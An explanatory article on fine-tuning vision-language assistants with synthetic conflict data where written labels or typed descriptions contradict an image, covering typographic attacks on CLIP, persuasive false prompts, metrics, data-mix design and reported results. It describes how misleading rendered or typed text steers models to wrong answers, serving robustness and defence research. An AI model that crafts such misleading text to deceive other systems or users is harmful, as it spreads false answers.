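# Fine-tuning vision-language assistants on synthetic text–image conflict data

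## How written text can override what an image shows

A vision-language assistant is a chat model that takes images and typed text and answers in text. People use these assistants to describe photographs, read receipts and road signs, and pull figures out of scanned documents. The assistants are prone to following written text when it conflicts with what an image shows. For example, if a photograph shows an apple with a paper label that says "pear", an assistant asked which fruit is in the picture may answer "pear", although the apple is in plain view. Developers try to correct this by training the assistant further on made-up examples in which the writing and the picture support different answers. These are called conflict examples, whether they are used for training or testing.

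This mistake predates vision-language assistants. In 2021 OpenAI reported that misleading words placed in an image could change the answer of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. It called this a typographic attack. Gizmodo reported the best-known case, in which the researchers taped a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to an apple and CLIP identified the fruit as an iPod. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) describes the same attack using the word "bee" and a Granny Smith apple, which CLIP labelled a bee with more than 98% confidence. Researchers have since built large test sets of such images, including the 1,162 real-world pictures that Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues collected in *SCAM* (2025).

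The CLIP cases need some caution because CLIP has to pick a caption from a list. If the list offers only "apple" and "iPod", neither caption is fully right for a picture that contains both an apple and the word "iPod". In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) added captions that covered both, such as one for a cat with the word "dog" written on it, and CLIP could then tell the animal from the writing. An assistant can describe both in a sentence, but the right answer still depends on the question. For an apple labelled "pear", the answer to "Which fruit is this?" is "apple", and the answer to "Which word is on the label?" is "pear".

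### The parts of an assistant

Most assistants have three parts. The vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connector, a small network sometimes called a projector, adapter or merger, converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then uses the converted patches and the words of the question to produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

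Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this as a formula. With x for the image, q for the question and a for the answer:

Z = P(E(x)), and p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

E is the vision encoder, P the connector and f the language model. The function emb looks up the numbers that the language model uses to represent each typed token, and the square brackets join the two sequences end to end. The patches therefore enter the language model as if they were words. In Lee and colleagues' system, the encoder has about 400 million weights (adjustable numbers), the connector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. Although the language model is by far the largest part, it receives nothing of the apple except Z.

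The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with downloadable weights in which the connector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token. Further connectors add features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Some other models have no pretrained vision encoder. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass lightly processed patches straight to the language model, which must then learn to interpret images from scratch. They predict that such models will catch up with the usual design at training budgets well below those of current flagships, though considerably later on tasks that involve reading text in images. A developer who wants to repair a model can retrain the vision encoder alone only if the model has one.

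### Rendered text and prompt text

Text reaches the language model by two routes. Rendered text is part of the image, like the paper label, a street sign or a scanned page. Prompt text is what someone types or pastes into the text input. The false claim about the apple could be the label in the photograph, or a typed sentence, "The fruit in this photo is a pear", next to a photograph of an apple with no label. In the formula, the label is part of x and passes through the encoder and the connector, while the typed sentence is part of the text sequence and passes through neither.

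A result for typed text may not hold for text in an image, or the reverse, partly because a model has to read a label in an image before the label can mislead it. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same material as typed text and as images of text, with no conflicts between text and image. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, solved 94% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems from typed text but 31% from images. On questions about scientific articles, almost every model did better from images of the pages. The choice of font in the images changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. Sun and colleagues attributed most of the gap to reduced effort rather than misreading, since models given only an image wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and left out the working. Even a word that the encoder has captured perfectly may therefore affect the answer differently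 from the same word typed.

The routes also differ in who appears to be making the claim. A typed claim appears to come from the user, so a model may accept it out of deference. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this route with typed messages written to persuade the model of something the image contradicts. Text inside an image, such as a label on an apple, doesn't come with a request to agree. *VisualTrust* (2026) makes this distinction for video, placing false claims inside the frame without anyone in the conversation asking the model to endorse them. If a model accepts false claims in the first kind of test but not in the second, its weakness may have more to do with a tendency to agree with users than with vision.

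Training only the vision encoder can change what the language model receives from a paper label in an image, but it doesn't affect text typed in the prompt, which bypasses the encoder. Training the language model on false typed descriptions may teach it to rely less on typed descriptions, but whether this extends to words on paper labels is an open question. Much of the evidence on conflict training comes from prompt text, so a reader interested in labels and signs needs to check whether the text was in the prompt or the image before relying on a reported number.

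A model's preference between an image and typed text can change with the material they contain. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, showed six models an image of one arithmetic problem beside the typed text of a different problem, and then made either the image or the text harder to read. Five of the six moved away from hard-to-read text more strongly than from a hard-to-read image. When the conflict was between a chart and a typed report, all six moved away from a hard-to-read chart more strongly than from a hard-to-read report.

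### Text dominance and the text preference ratio

Text dominance means following text, rendered or typed, when the visual evidence supports another answer. A model shows it when it calls an apple labelled "pear" a pear. If the label is on a closed box, "pear" is a sensible guess rather than text dominance, because nothing visible supports another answer. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) points out that conflicts can arise with no misleading text present. A model that calls a blue-painted apple red, because apples usually are, is relying on habits learned from language, so the term doesn't cover that error.

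Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, use the same phrase for how a model distributes its attention, the weight it gives each piece of input as it writes. Their index divides the average attention a text token receives by the average a non-text token receives. They describe the index as a diagnostic, not a measure of what caused an answer. It also suits the apple example poorly, because the word "pear" on the label arrives as image patches, so attention to the label would count as attention to the image. A definition based on the model's answers avoids this problem.

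The usual measure based on answers is the text preference ratio. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, define it for prompt text by running the model three times on each question: with the image only, with the text only and with both. They keep the cases in which the image-only and text-only answers differ. In each of these the combined answer matches the text-only answer, matches the image-only answer or matches neither, and then

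text preference ratio = text-following answers / (text-following answers + image-following answers)

Suppose there are 100 such disagreements, each a fruit photograph with a false typed sentence beside it. Sixty answers follow the sentence, 20 follow the image and 20 follow neither, perhaps because the model names a third fruit or declines to choose. The ratio is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%. The model follows the text in only 60% of all the disagreements, and the ratio is higher because its denominator excludes the "neither" answers.

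Leaving out the "neither" answers can make a fix look more effective than it is. If training turns 40 of the 60 text-following answers into "I can't tell", the counts become 20 text-following, 20 image-following and 60 "neither". The ratio falls from 75% to 50%, even though the model recognises no more apples than before. The ratio means little unless it is reported with accuracy and the number of "neither" answers.

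The image answer is whatever the model answers when it has only the image, even if it is wrong. If the model identifies the unlabelled apple as a peach, then "peach" counts as following the image. Deng and colleagues also apply the ratio to matching text, which agrees with the image and helps to answer the question. If the model answers "peach" from the image alone and the text correctly identifies an apple, following the text is the better choice. A low ratio is therefore desirable when the text is false, but may be undesirable when the text matches the image.

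Text inside an image needs a different set-up, with a second picture for comparison, because the model can't be given the labelled photograph without the label. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use an image-editing model to remove selected words from street scenes. They also make versions with compatible, unrelated or conflicting words. For the apple, a photograph taken before the label was added would work.

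The ratio can also miss gradual change because it counts only final answers. Ghosh and colleagues add a finer measure, the log-probability of the text's answer minus that of the image's answer, with each log-probability divided by the answer's length in tokens. If the model gives "pear" a probability of 0.6 and "apple" 0.2, and each is a single token, the margin is ln(0.6 / 0.2), about 1.1. Training that changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.35 cuts the margin to about 0.25, but "pear" is still the most likely answer. The margin does not always match the model's behaviour. In their arithmetic tests, it favoured the same source as the written answer in about 75% of the trials in which that answer clearly matched one source.

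### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a model to reproduce given answers. Each example consists of an image x, a question q and a target answer a. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p(a | x, q) over the examples. If the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.2 for the labelled photograph, the loss for that example is 1.61; at 0.9 it is 0.11. The model may learn any rule that yields the target answers. If the text is false in every example, "ignore all text" is such a rule, which is partly why Deng and colleagues also include examples whose text matches the image.

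In preference training, the developer supplies a better answer and a worse one, such as "apple" and "pear" for the labelled apple. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. The loss falls as the trained model, measured against that copy, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Both probabilities can therefore drop, as long as "pear" drops further. The developer can also pair two images with the same answer, "apple". Training then raises the probability of that answer given a picture of an apple, relative to its probability given a picture without one.

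In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a reward function scores them. Lee and colleagues sample eight responses to each problem and compare each score with the group's average. Suppose two responses to the labelled apple are "apple", with a reward of 1, and six are "pear", with a reward of 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes responses like the "apple" ones more likely and responses like the "pear" ones less likely. If all eight are "pear", every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that photograph. Whether training discourages reading depends on what is rewarded. Lee and colleagues rendered whole mathematics problems as images, so their model could get the reward for a correct answer only by reading the text.

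Developers can combine any of these methods with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which limits which weights change. The developer keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, and thin matrices of width 16 add about 131,000, or less than 1%. This saves memory and makes the change easy to remove, but the model can still lose other abilities because even a small addition can change every answer.

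### What a fix has to show

Evaluating a trained fix involves measuring how much it reduces text dominance and how it affects reading ability, meaning accuracy on questions that a model can answer only by reading rendered text.

Relying on written text can mislead a model about what an image shows, but it helps in nearly all other cases. Li and colleagues asked 20 models to work out where street photographs were taken. Editing conflicting signs into the scenes raised the median error from 282 km to 1,347 km, but all 20 models did better with the original signs than with those signs removed. Developers put a lot of work into teaching models to read text. The Qwen team, for example, gathered 30 million real-world images for text recognition and some seven million documents for page reading. Conflict examples in which the right answer is always to ignore the text work against this training.

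Asking a model to name labelled fruit cannot show whether fine-tuning has stopped it from reading labels. If an apple carries a label with a different word, a model that no longer reads labels will answer "apple", and so will one that reads the label but trusts the fruit. To tell them apart, testers have to ask which word is on the label.

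## Choosing the right answers and building the conflict examples

Before making any conflict examples, a developer has to decide what the model should answer, which depends on both the question and the picture. The table shows the target answers for a label with the word "pear" on it. In three rows the label is on an apple, and in the other it is on a closed, opaque jar.

| Question | Where the label is | Target answer | Answer from a model that ignores text |
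|---|---|---|---|
| What is this? | On an apple | An apple | An apple |
| What does the label say? | On an apple | "Pear" | A guess, probably "apple" |
| What is in this closed jar? | On an opaque jar | Pears, going by the label | A guess, or "I can't tell" |
| Does the label fit? | On an apple | No, the label reads "pear" but the fruit is an apple | A guess, since it has only the fruit to go on |

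A rule to ignore text in the image works only when the user asks "What is this?" about a labelled fruit. If the user asks what the label says, the right answer is the written word, even if it doesn't match the fruit. When a jar's label is the only evidence of its contents, a model that ignores the label has to guess. To judge whether a label fits, the model has to read the word, recognise the fruit and compare them.

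Fine-tuning can accidentally teach a model to ignore text. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a LLaVA-1.5 model only on questions about objects in photographs with false words printed on them. The model then answered "computer monitor" to a question whose correct answer was the word "iMac". *Dyslexify* (2025) describes modified versions of CLIP that classify objects better than the originals when the picture contains misleading words, and about as well on ordinary image sets. These two comparisons don't test reading, so they wouldn't show whether the modified models had become worse at it.

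The developer also has to choose how much detail the answer includes. "An apple, although the label reads 'pear'" makes the model use both the fruit and the writing, but a model trained on many such answers may start commenting on labels that nobody asked about. When a jar's contents aren't visible, "Pears, going by the label" is more useful than "pears" because it makes clear that the model hasn't seen inside.

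Each question needs examples with correct labels too. Otherwise the answer to "Does the label fit?" is always no, and the model can learn to give that answer without using the image.

### How far to trust a label

If the fruit is hard to make out, the right answer may depend on how reliable labels are. Suppose the photograph is blurred, the fruit must be an apple or a pear, and both are equally common. What is visible favours apple by 4 to 1, so without a label the model should give apple a probability of 80%. But the label reads "pear". If labels are right 95% of the time, a "pear" label appears on 95% of pears and 5% of apples. Provided that labelling mistakes have nothing to do with how the photograph looks, the two pieces of evidence multiply:

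apple : pear = 4 × 0.05 : 1 × 0.95 = 0.20 : 0.95 = 4 : 19

The odds therefore favor pear by 19 to 4, a probability of about 83%. If labels are right only half the time, a "pear" label is as likely on an apple as on a pear, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 for apple, a probability of 80%. Pear becomes the more likely answer when labels are right more than 80% of the time.

The next table gives the probability of apple when the label reads "pear". It repeats the calculation for a clear photograph, in which the visible evidence favours apple by 99 to 1, and for the closed jar, which could equally well hold apples or pears.

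| How often labels are right | Blurred photograph | Clear photograph | Closed jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17% | 84% | 5% |
| 50% | 80% | 99% | 50% |
| 10% | 97% | over 99% | 90% |

In supervised fine-tuning, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right in the training examples. The model therefore learns how far to trust labels from the share of them that are false. If nine labels in ten are false, the best answer in training for a closed jar labelled "pear" is "apple", which would usually be wrong in a real kitchen. Photographs that clearly show the apple are much safer to train on, because the answer is "apple" whatever the label.

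This only illustrates what the examples reward. A real assistant may not combine evidence so neatly, and the two kinds of evidence may not be independent. For example, people may be more likely to mislabel an apple that looks like a pear.

### Printing wrong names on photographs

The easiest way to make a conflict is to print a wrong name on an existing photograph. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) describes ImageNet-T, a test set of 50,000 photographs with false class names. A program added the names in one font style at the same eight coordinates. If a developer used such pictures for training, the model could learn to ignore text only in that font or at those positions, and still classify an apple by a wrong handwritten label.

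Waseda and colleagues varied the size, colour and position of their printed words, and rejected positions that would cover writing already in the photograph. They built about 276,000 pairs of images and questions in roughly three hours, and only two steps needed a graphics processor. However, a model could still learn to recognise the added words, partly because those in the object questions all use a single font. The added words are always false, and the answers to the reading questions come from writing originally in the scene, so a model could do well on both kinds of question by discounting anything that looks pasted on.

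The choice of wrong word also matters. ImageNet-T uses a random wrong class. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) does too, but puts it in a caption in the prompt's text. Random choice is easy to automate, but it produces many weak conflicts, such as an apple labelled "bus". Waseda and colleagues took wrong words from a tree of object categories, at three distances from the right one. The closest words misled models most. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.5% on multiple-choice questions with distant words and 58.0% with close ones.

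Choosing wrong labels at random also leaves the labels useful as evidence, even when half of them are false. Suppose there are eleven kinds of fruit, half the labels are right, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the ten wrong names. An apple then has a "pear" label only 5% of the time, while a pear has one 50% of the time. For the blurred photograph, a "pear" label changes the odds of apple to pear from 4 to 1 to 4 × 0.05 to 1 × 0.50, so the probability of pear is about 71%. The developer can remove this evidence by swapping labels within pairs, so that "pear" appears on apples as often as on pears.

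### Having a language model write false descriptions

A language model can write a false description to go beside the picture. This produces prompt text, so the earlier caution about labels applies.

To build a test set for *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and a list of the objects in the picture and their relations. Their prompt contained rules for plausible wrong answers, such as replacing a colour with another colour, changing a count by one or two, or swapping left and right. GPT-4o then wrote two descriptions of three to five sentences each, one true and one false, that were meant to differ in exactly one claim. Two researchers checked every pair and discarded about 8% of the candidates, which left 5,969. This checking takes the most effort, because a fluent description can contain a second, unintended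 mistake.

Matched pairs remove most clues in the wording, since the true and false versions have almost the same length, tone and vocabulary, but some clues can remain. In one published pair, the false description says a man's blonde hair contrasts with the gray walls, and the true one says the same of his gray hair. Only the false version makes sense, because gray hair wouldn't contrast with gray walls. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to distrust whichever description is more coherent.

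For questions about whether an object is present, the right answer is always "no", because under the prompt's rules the false description always mentions an object that isn't in the image. That is tolerable in a test, but in training it would reward a model for denying that objects are present.

Persuasive style is another possible shortcut. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write false claims in four styles: repetition, argument, expert opinion and emotional appeal. After one message, GPT-4o kept its correct answer on 26.4% of questions when the message repeated the claim and on 79.6% when it argued for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite, keeping its correct answer on 59.3% of questions after repetition and 10.5% after argument. A training set written in one style could therefore miss the style that misleads a particular model most. The messages also follow set forms. In three of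 the four styles, the false claim comes after the words "Therefore, we have to accept that", so a model could learn to reject claims that follow those words without checking the picture.

### Editing the picture and keeping the text

The developer can also keep the text and change the picture. A counterfactual image is a version of a picture with one important detail changed, such as a green apple in place of a red one. The caption "a red apple" is then true of only one of the two pictures, and a model that uses only the text can't tell which.

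Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CF-VLM*, trained models on such pictures. Their largest training set paired each of 8.6 million captioned images with one counterfactual example. The image generator SDXL made the pictures, and a language model wrote new captions where needed. Some examples changed only the picture, while others changed both the picture and the caption to describe a different but consistent scene. Each training batch contained equal numbers of original and counterfactual examples.

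The training used three losses. One was the usual loss for matching images to captions, which protects what the model already knows. Another dealt with pictures that had changed while the caption stayed the same:

loss = max(0, S(edited image, caption) − S(original image, caption) + m)

S measures how well an image and a caption match, and m is the required gap between scores. When there are several edited images, the formula uses the one that matches the caption best. If m is 0.2 and the red apple scores 0.7 and the green one 0.6, the loss is 0.1. The loss falls to zero once the red apple's score is 0.2 higher than the green one's.

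The remaining loss trains the model to score the original pair higher than pairs in which both picture and caption changed. This is a questionable target for conflict training because the changed pairs can still match. A picture of a green apple fits the caption "a green apple", yet the loss pushes its score below that of the original. Since SDXL made the counterfactual pictures, the model could also partly satisfy this loss by recognising generated images.

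The method improved the matching of pictures to captions. On ARO, a benchmark of attributes and relations between objects, Qwen-VL 7B scored 93.2% with the method, compared with 86.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87.5% after fine-tuning with false captions. On two other benchmarks, the method beat fine-tuning with false captions by 3.4 and 2.1 percentage points. The counterfactual examples doubled the amount of training data, which may explain some of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. None of these benchmarks tested labels or other text rendered in images.

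For labels, a developer could photograph an apple labelled "pear", then use an editing model to turn the apple into a pear without changing the label. The right answer to "What is this?" changes from "apple" to "pear". A model that always goes by the label, or always rejects it, will get at least one of the two images wrong. Each example needs an image edit, and someone has to check that the new fruit is convincing and the label unchanged.

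### Changing only the words in a scene

Li and colleagues built SIGNPOST-Bench by keeping the scene in street photographs and replacing the writing. A language model chose up to three pieces of writing in each photograph and suggested replacements. Each photograph needs four edits, one to remove the writing and one each to insert compatible, unrelated and conflicting words. This takes far more work than printing a word in a fixed font, but the new words look like part of the scene.

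In a check of 120 edited images, people could fully read the new words in 105 and partly read them in the other 15. The edits damaged the surroundings only slightly, averaging 1.14 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). Partly readable words are a problem for training because the developer can't tell whether the model relied on the scene or failed to read the sign.

Editing can also leave traces, so if only the false signs are edited, a model can learn to distrust edited areas. The compatible replacements guard against this because they are edited but still suit the place. Compared with the versions without the selected writing, they reduced the average location error by 379 km, while unrelated words increased it by 959 km and conflicting words by 1,577 km. The models therefore responded to the meaning of the words as well as to the presence of writing. The harm from unrelated words is a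 reason to include some in training.

Unedited signs can also mislead. One of the photographs shows Holland, Michigan, where the writing may suggest the Netherlands while the surroundings suggest North America. A developer who assumes that all unedited text supports the right answer will teach the model some errors.

### Which false text misleads models most

Some conflicts are much harder for models than others. In *When Helpful Text Hurts*, Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of prompt text in a test they call the Textual Reliability Ladder. They kept the image, question and answer options the same and changed only the text beside them. The table shows the five kinds, using their example of a photograph of boys building sandcastles. The question is what the boys are doing, and "fighting" is one of the wrong options.

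| Kind of text | True of the image? | About the question? | Answer it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes | Yes | The right one | The boys are making something out of sand |
| Off-question | Yes | No | None | The sky is cloudy and there are seabirds |
| Contradictory | No | Yes | None of those listed | The boys are flying a kite |
| Option-redirecting | No | Yes | One wrong option | The boys are wrestling |
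| Irrelevant | No | No | None | A passage from an unrelated encyclopedia article |

The faithful texts came from existing datasets, and the irrelevant ones came from Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the off-question, contradictory and redirecting texts. A redirecting text had to support its wrong option without naming it, so a text supporting "fighting" could use the word "wrestling" instead. It also had to be about as long as the faithful text for the same question. Two people checked every text separately, and Le and colleagues kept only those that both accepted.

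They tested six models on four sets of 1,000 questions each, using a prompt that warned the models that the added text might be inaccurate. Redirecting text gave the lowest accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and question set. They highlight a drop of 53.1 percentage points for InternVL3.5-4B on science questions. The model answered 88.6% correctly with no added text and 35.5% with redirecting text, and it chose the option that the text supported 63.8% of the time. Their full results include a slightly larger drop of 54.0 points for the 8B version.

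Contradictory text had much less effect than redirecting text. InternVL3.5-4B still scored 87.9% on the same science questions when given contradictory text. Length may explain part of the difference, because the redirecting texts for those questions averaged 53 tokens and the contradictory ones only six. But it probably doesn't explain all of it, because the gap remained on a set of video questions where the redirecting texts averaged 14 tokens and the contradictory ones 10. On those questions, the model scored 52.0% with redirecting text, 69.9% with contradictory text and 70.1% with neither.

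This suggests that many easy conflict examples would be a poor use of a training budget. False text is more useful when it addresses the question, gives specific details and supports one plausible wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found such answers automatically by taking the wrong option to which their models gave the highest average probability. On an apple, a label reading "Conference, ripe and ready to eat" might be harder than one reading "pear", since Conference is a variety of pear and the label doesn't name the fruit. The ladder covered only prompt text, so its ranking may not hold for labels. But conflicting place names on street signs did more harm than unrelated words, which is some evidence that it does.

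The training data still needs faithful text alongside the hard examples, because a model that learned to reject every description would lose the benefit of accurate ones. Faithful text gave the highest accuracy in all 24 combinations and raised InternVL3.5-4B to 98.3% on the science questions.

Le and colleagues froze their models' weights because, they argued, fine-tuning would make the results hard to interpret. A trained model might resist false text because it had become better at the task in general, or because it had learned always to distrust added text. Its apparent resistance would also depend on which kinds of text the training included and in what proportions. Freezing the models makes sense in a study of what misleads them, but it means the ladder doesn't test whether training on redirecting text works.

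### A worked data mix

A developer who wants to correct a model's mistakes about labels could start with 10,000 examples, divided as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and the best proportions depend on the model and its use.

| Examples | Picture | Question | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Visible object with a false label | What is this? | The visible object |
| 2,000 | Visible object with a true label | What is this? | The visible object |
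| 1,000 | Visible object with unrelated words or no words | What is this? | The visible object |
| 1,000 | Visible object, half with false labels and half with true ones | What does the label say? | The word as written |
| 1,000 | Visible object, half with false labels and half with true ones | Does the label fit? | Yes or no, with the reason |
| 1,000 | Closed container with a label | What is in it? | The contents named on the label |
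| 2,000 | Documents, charts, signs and packaging | Questions that require reading | The answer in the writing |

Half the labels on visible objects are false, which makes 3,000 false labels in all. The developer swaps names within pairs, so "pear" appears as often on apples as on pears. The label therefore doesn't indicate which fruit is present, and the model has to use the image. For closed containers, the target answer always follows the label. The model can learn both rules because the image shows whether the contents are visible.

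If half the labels on visible objects in training are false, the model may trust labels too little when a photograph is blurred. Outside the training set, most labels are right, and a blurred fruit labelled "pear" usually is a pear. The developer can add more true labels, but this leaves fewer conflicts to learn from. Alternatively, the developer can use only clear photographs for the conflicts, so that the right answer doesn't depend on how common false labels are, but then the model gets no practice with conflicts in unclear photographs.

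The 4,000 examples without false labels, in the last four rows, protect the model's ability to read text and use true labels. Waseda and colleagues went further by making half of their 16,000 examples reading questions, which largely preserved their models' reading ability. Deng and colleagues took a similar approach for prompt text, using 1,000 examples that included true, false and irrelevant text.

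Programs can produce much of the ordinary reading material. In *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write code that generated text-heavy images such as documents, charts and tables. A second language model wrote questions and answers from the code, so it had the exact text and didn't need to read the image. They made 400,000 images with 11 drawing tools, and varied the topics and styles by giving the language model short descriptions of imaginary people. The system can also target one kind of image. Training on 7,000 synthetic nutrition labels was enough for their model to beat most open models at answering questions about photographs of real labels.

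False typed descriptions need their own set of examples, because the mix above contains only rendered text. The five kinds in the ladder are a reasonable starting point, combined with plenty of accurate descriptions so that the model doesn't learn to distrust everything a user types.

### Checking the examples

The developer should first check that the model can recognise the fruit without a label. If it already calls the bare apple a peach, a wrong answer to the labelled version is weak evidence that the label misled it. Zhang and colleagues began with 2,000 questions and kept the 920 that every model answered correctly before seeing any false message. For part of their analysis, Li, Cheng and colleagues kept questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five with the true description beside the image. This filter is weaker because a model could pass it by copying the answer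 from the description. The developer should also ask the model to read each label, since an unreadable word can't create a conflict.

The developer can look for giveaways by training a small classifier to separate true labels from false ones using only the label, cropped out of the picture. If the names are balanced, the classifier should be right about half the time. A score of 70% would mean that the font, the position or traces of editing differ between the two groups, and the assistant could learn to use that difference too. The same test works for typed descriptions without their images. It would probably have caught the phrase "Therefore, we have to accept that" if the true messages lacked it.

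People still need to check whether each question has one defensible answer. "What is this?" is a poor question about a cereal box, because the writing on the box is good evidence of what it is. Placing false words too close to the correct text can also make it unclear, even to people, which words a question refers to. For this reason, Waseda and colleagues excluded the nearest third of positions when they added false words to reading questions.

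All versions of a scene should go into the same data split. If the apple labelled "pear" is in the training set and the same apple labelled "apple" is in the test set, the model may answer correctly because it has memorized the photograph.

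## Supervised fine-tuning on true, false and irrelevant text

Once a developer has built conflict examples, the simplest way to use them is supervised fine-tuning. When prompt text t accompanies the image x and question q, the loss is still the average negative log-probability of the target answer a. Over n examples, it is

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(a | x, t, q)

If an answer has several tokens, log p is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

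Deng and colleagues trained models to resist false text in the prompt by fine-tuning them on true, false and irrelevant text. In one of their examples, the model must name the green vegetable in a photograph of a pizza topped with green pepper. The true description mentions pepper, the false one mentions broccoli, and the irrelevant text comes from a biography of a Kentucky lawyer. The correct answer is "pepper" in all three cases.

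Suppose the model initially gives "pepper" a probability of 0.95 when the description is true and 0.1 when it is false. The losses are 0.05 and 2.30, so the example with the false description drives most of the early updates. If the model starts to reject typed text altogether, the loss on the example with the true description rises, and that example becomes important too.

### Training on 1,000 examples

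Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on 1,000 examples, with 200 of each of five kinds: text alone, and image questions with no added text, true text, false text or irrelevant text. The image questions came from VQAv2, a large collection of questions about everyday photographs, and didn't overlap with the test questions. They trained the models with LoRA for three passes through the data.

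GPT-4o wrote the true and false descriptions, with instructions to give each pair a similar sentence structure. As a check, Deng and colleagues gave models the descriptions without the images. GPT-4o then answered 90% of questions correctly from the true descriptions and 18% from the false ones.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 VQAv2 test questions. The "instruction" rows are for the untrained model with an instruction in the prompt to focus on the image. Every prompt with added text included a warning that the text might contain errors.

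| Model | No added text | True text | False text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, untrained | 79.45 | 92.32 | 28.69 | 79.43 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, instruction | 79.45 | 92.25 | 34.27 | 78.15 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, fine-tuned | 77.48 | 87.56 | 71.25 | 77.32 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 85.51 | 92.76 | 50.79 | 83.70 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, instruction | 85.51 | 92.62 | 54.78 | 82.82 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 84.18 | 87.01 | 82.72 | 84.00 |

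With false text, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 43 percentage points for LLaVA and 32 for Qwen. The instruction raised it by only 6 and 4 points, though it barely reduced accuracy when the text was true. Irrelevant text had little effect on accuracy even before fine-tuning.

The trained models made less use of true text. Before training, true text added 12.9 points to LLaVA's accuracy and 7.3 to Qwen's. After training, it added 10.1 points for LLaVA and 2.8 for Qwen, so Qwen lost more than half the benefit.

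The text preference ratio changed less consistently. With false text, it fell from 86% to 20% for LLaVA and from 29% to 7% for Qwen. With true text, LLaVA's ratio fell from 86% to 60%, but Qwen's rose from 13% to 37% even though its accuracy with true text went down. Wording may be part of the reason. The ratio counts two answers as different unless they match exactly, and fine-tuning can change how a model phrases its answers, so accuracy is the safer measure here.

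Training also beat instructions in a more recent comparison on typed captions that contradict pictures. *Grounding on Request* (Dassen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) required a model to answer correctly from the image and then to change its answer when the image changed. Averaged over three small models and four benchmarks, the models passed on 37% of items when told to use the image, and on 80% after LoRA training. The supervised loss included an added term that rewards the right change between paired images. On attribute values and concepts left out of training, the LoRA score fell to 71%.

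Dassen and colleagues also added one new word to the vocabulary to mean "use the image" and trained only the numbers that represent it. The model scored 66% on both familiar and held-out items. This is weaker than LoRA, but it leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and a second trained word can direct the model to follow the caption instead.

### How common false text must be

Deng and colleagues' training helps when false text is common and hurts when it's rare. They don't calculate where the balance lies, so the calculation here is not theirs, although it uses their accuracies. Let f be the share of relevant texts that are false. Training changes the average accuracy by

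f × (gain with false text) − (1 − f) × (loss with true text)

This is positive when f is greater than loss / (loss + gain). For LLaVA the break-even point is 4.76 / (4.76 + 42.56), or about 10%. For Qwen it is 5.75 / (5.75 + 31.93), or about 15%.

A developer could also leave the model untrained and delete all added text from the prompt. The next table compares the three options, again in per cent.

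| Share of texts that are false | LLaVA, untrained | LLaVA, fine-tuned | LLaVA, text deleted | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.1 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 90.7 | 86.8 | 85.5 |
| 20% | 79.6 | 84.3 | 79.5 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| 50% | 60.5 | 79.4 | 79.5 | 71.8 | 84.9 | 85.5 |

Both models do better without the training when 5% of the texts are false, but better with it when 20% are. Deleting the text becomes the best option when about 50% of the texts are false for LLaVA and 35% for Qwen.

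These break-even points are rough. With 1,000 test questions, the measured loss with true text could easily be off by a point or two, and a two-point change would move LLaVA's break-even to about 6% or 14%. The calculation also leaves out questions with no added text, on which fine-tuning lowered LLaVA's score by 2.0 points and Qwen's by 1.3. If four in five questions are of this kind, the break-even points rise to about 27% for LLaVA and 29% for Qwen. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake beside false text is five times as serious as one beside true text, the original break-even points fall to about 2% and 3%.

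Half the relevant texts in the training set were false. As with the labels on blurred fruit, training on so many false texts teaches a model to trust text less than it should in most uses. A smaller share of false texts might preserve more of the benefit of true text, but Deng and colleagues didn't test this.

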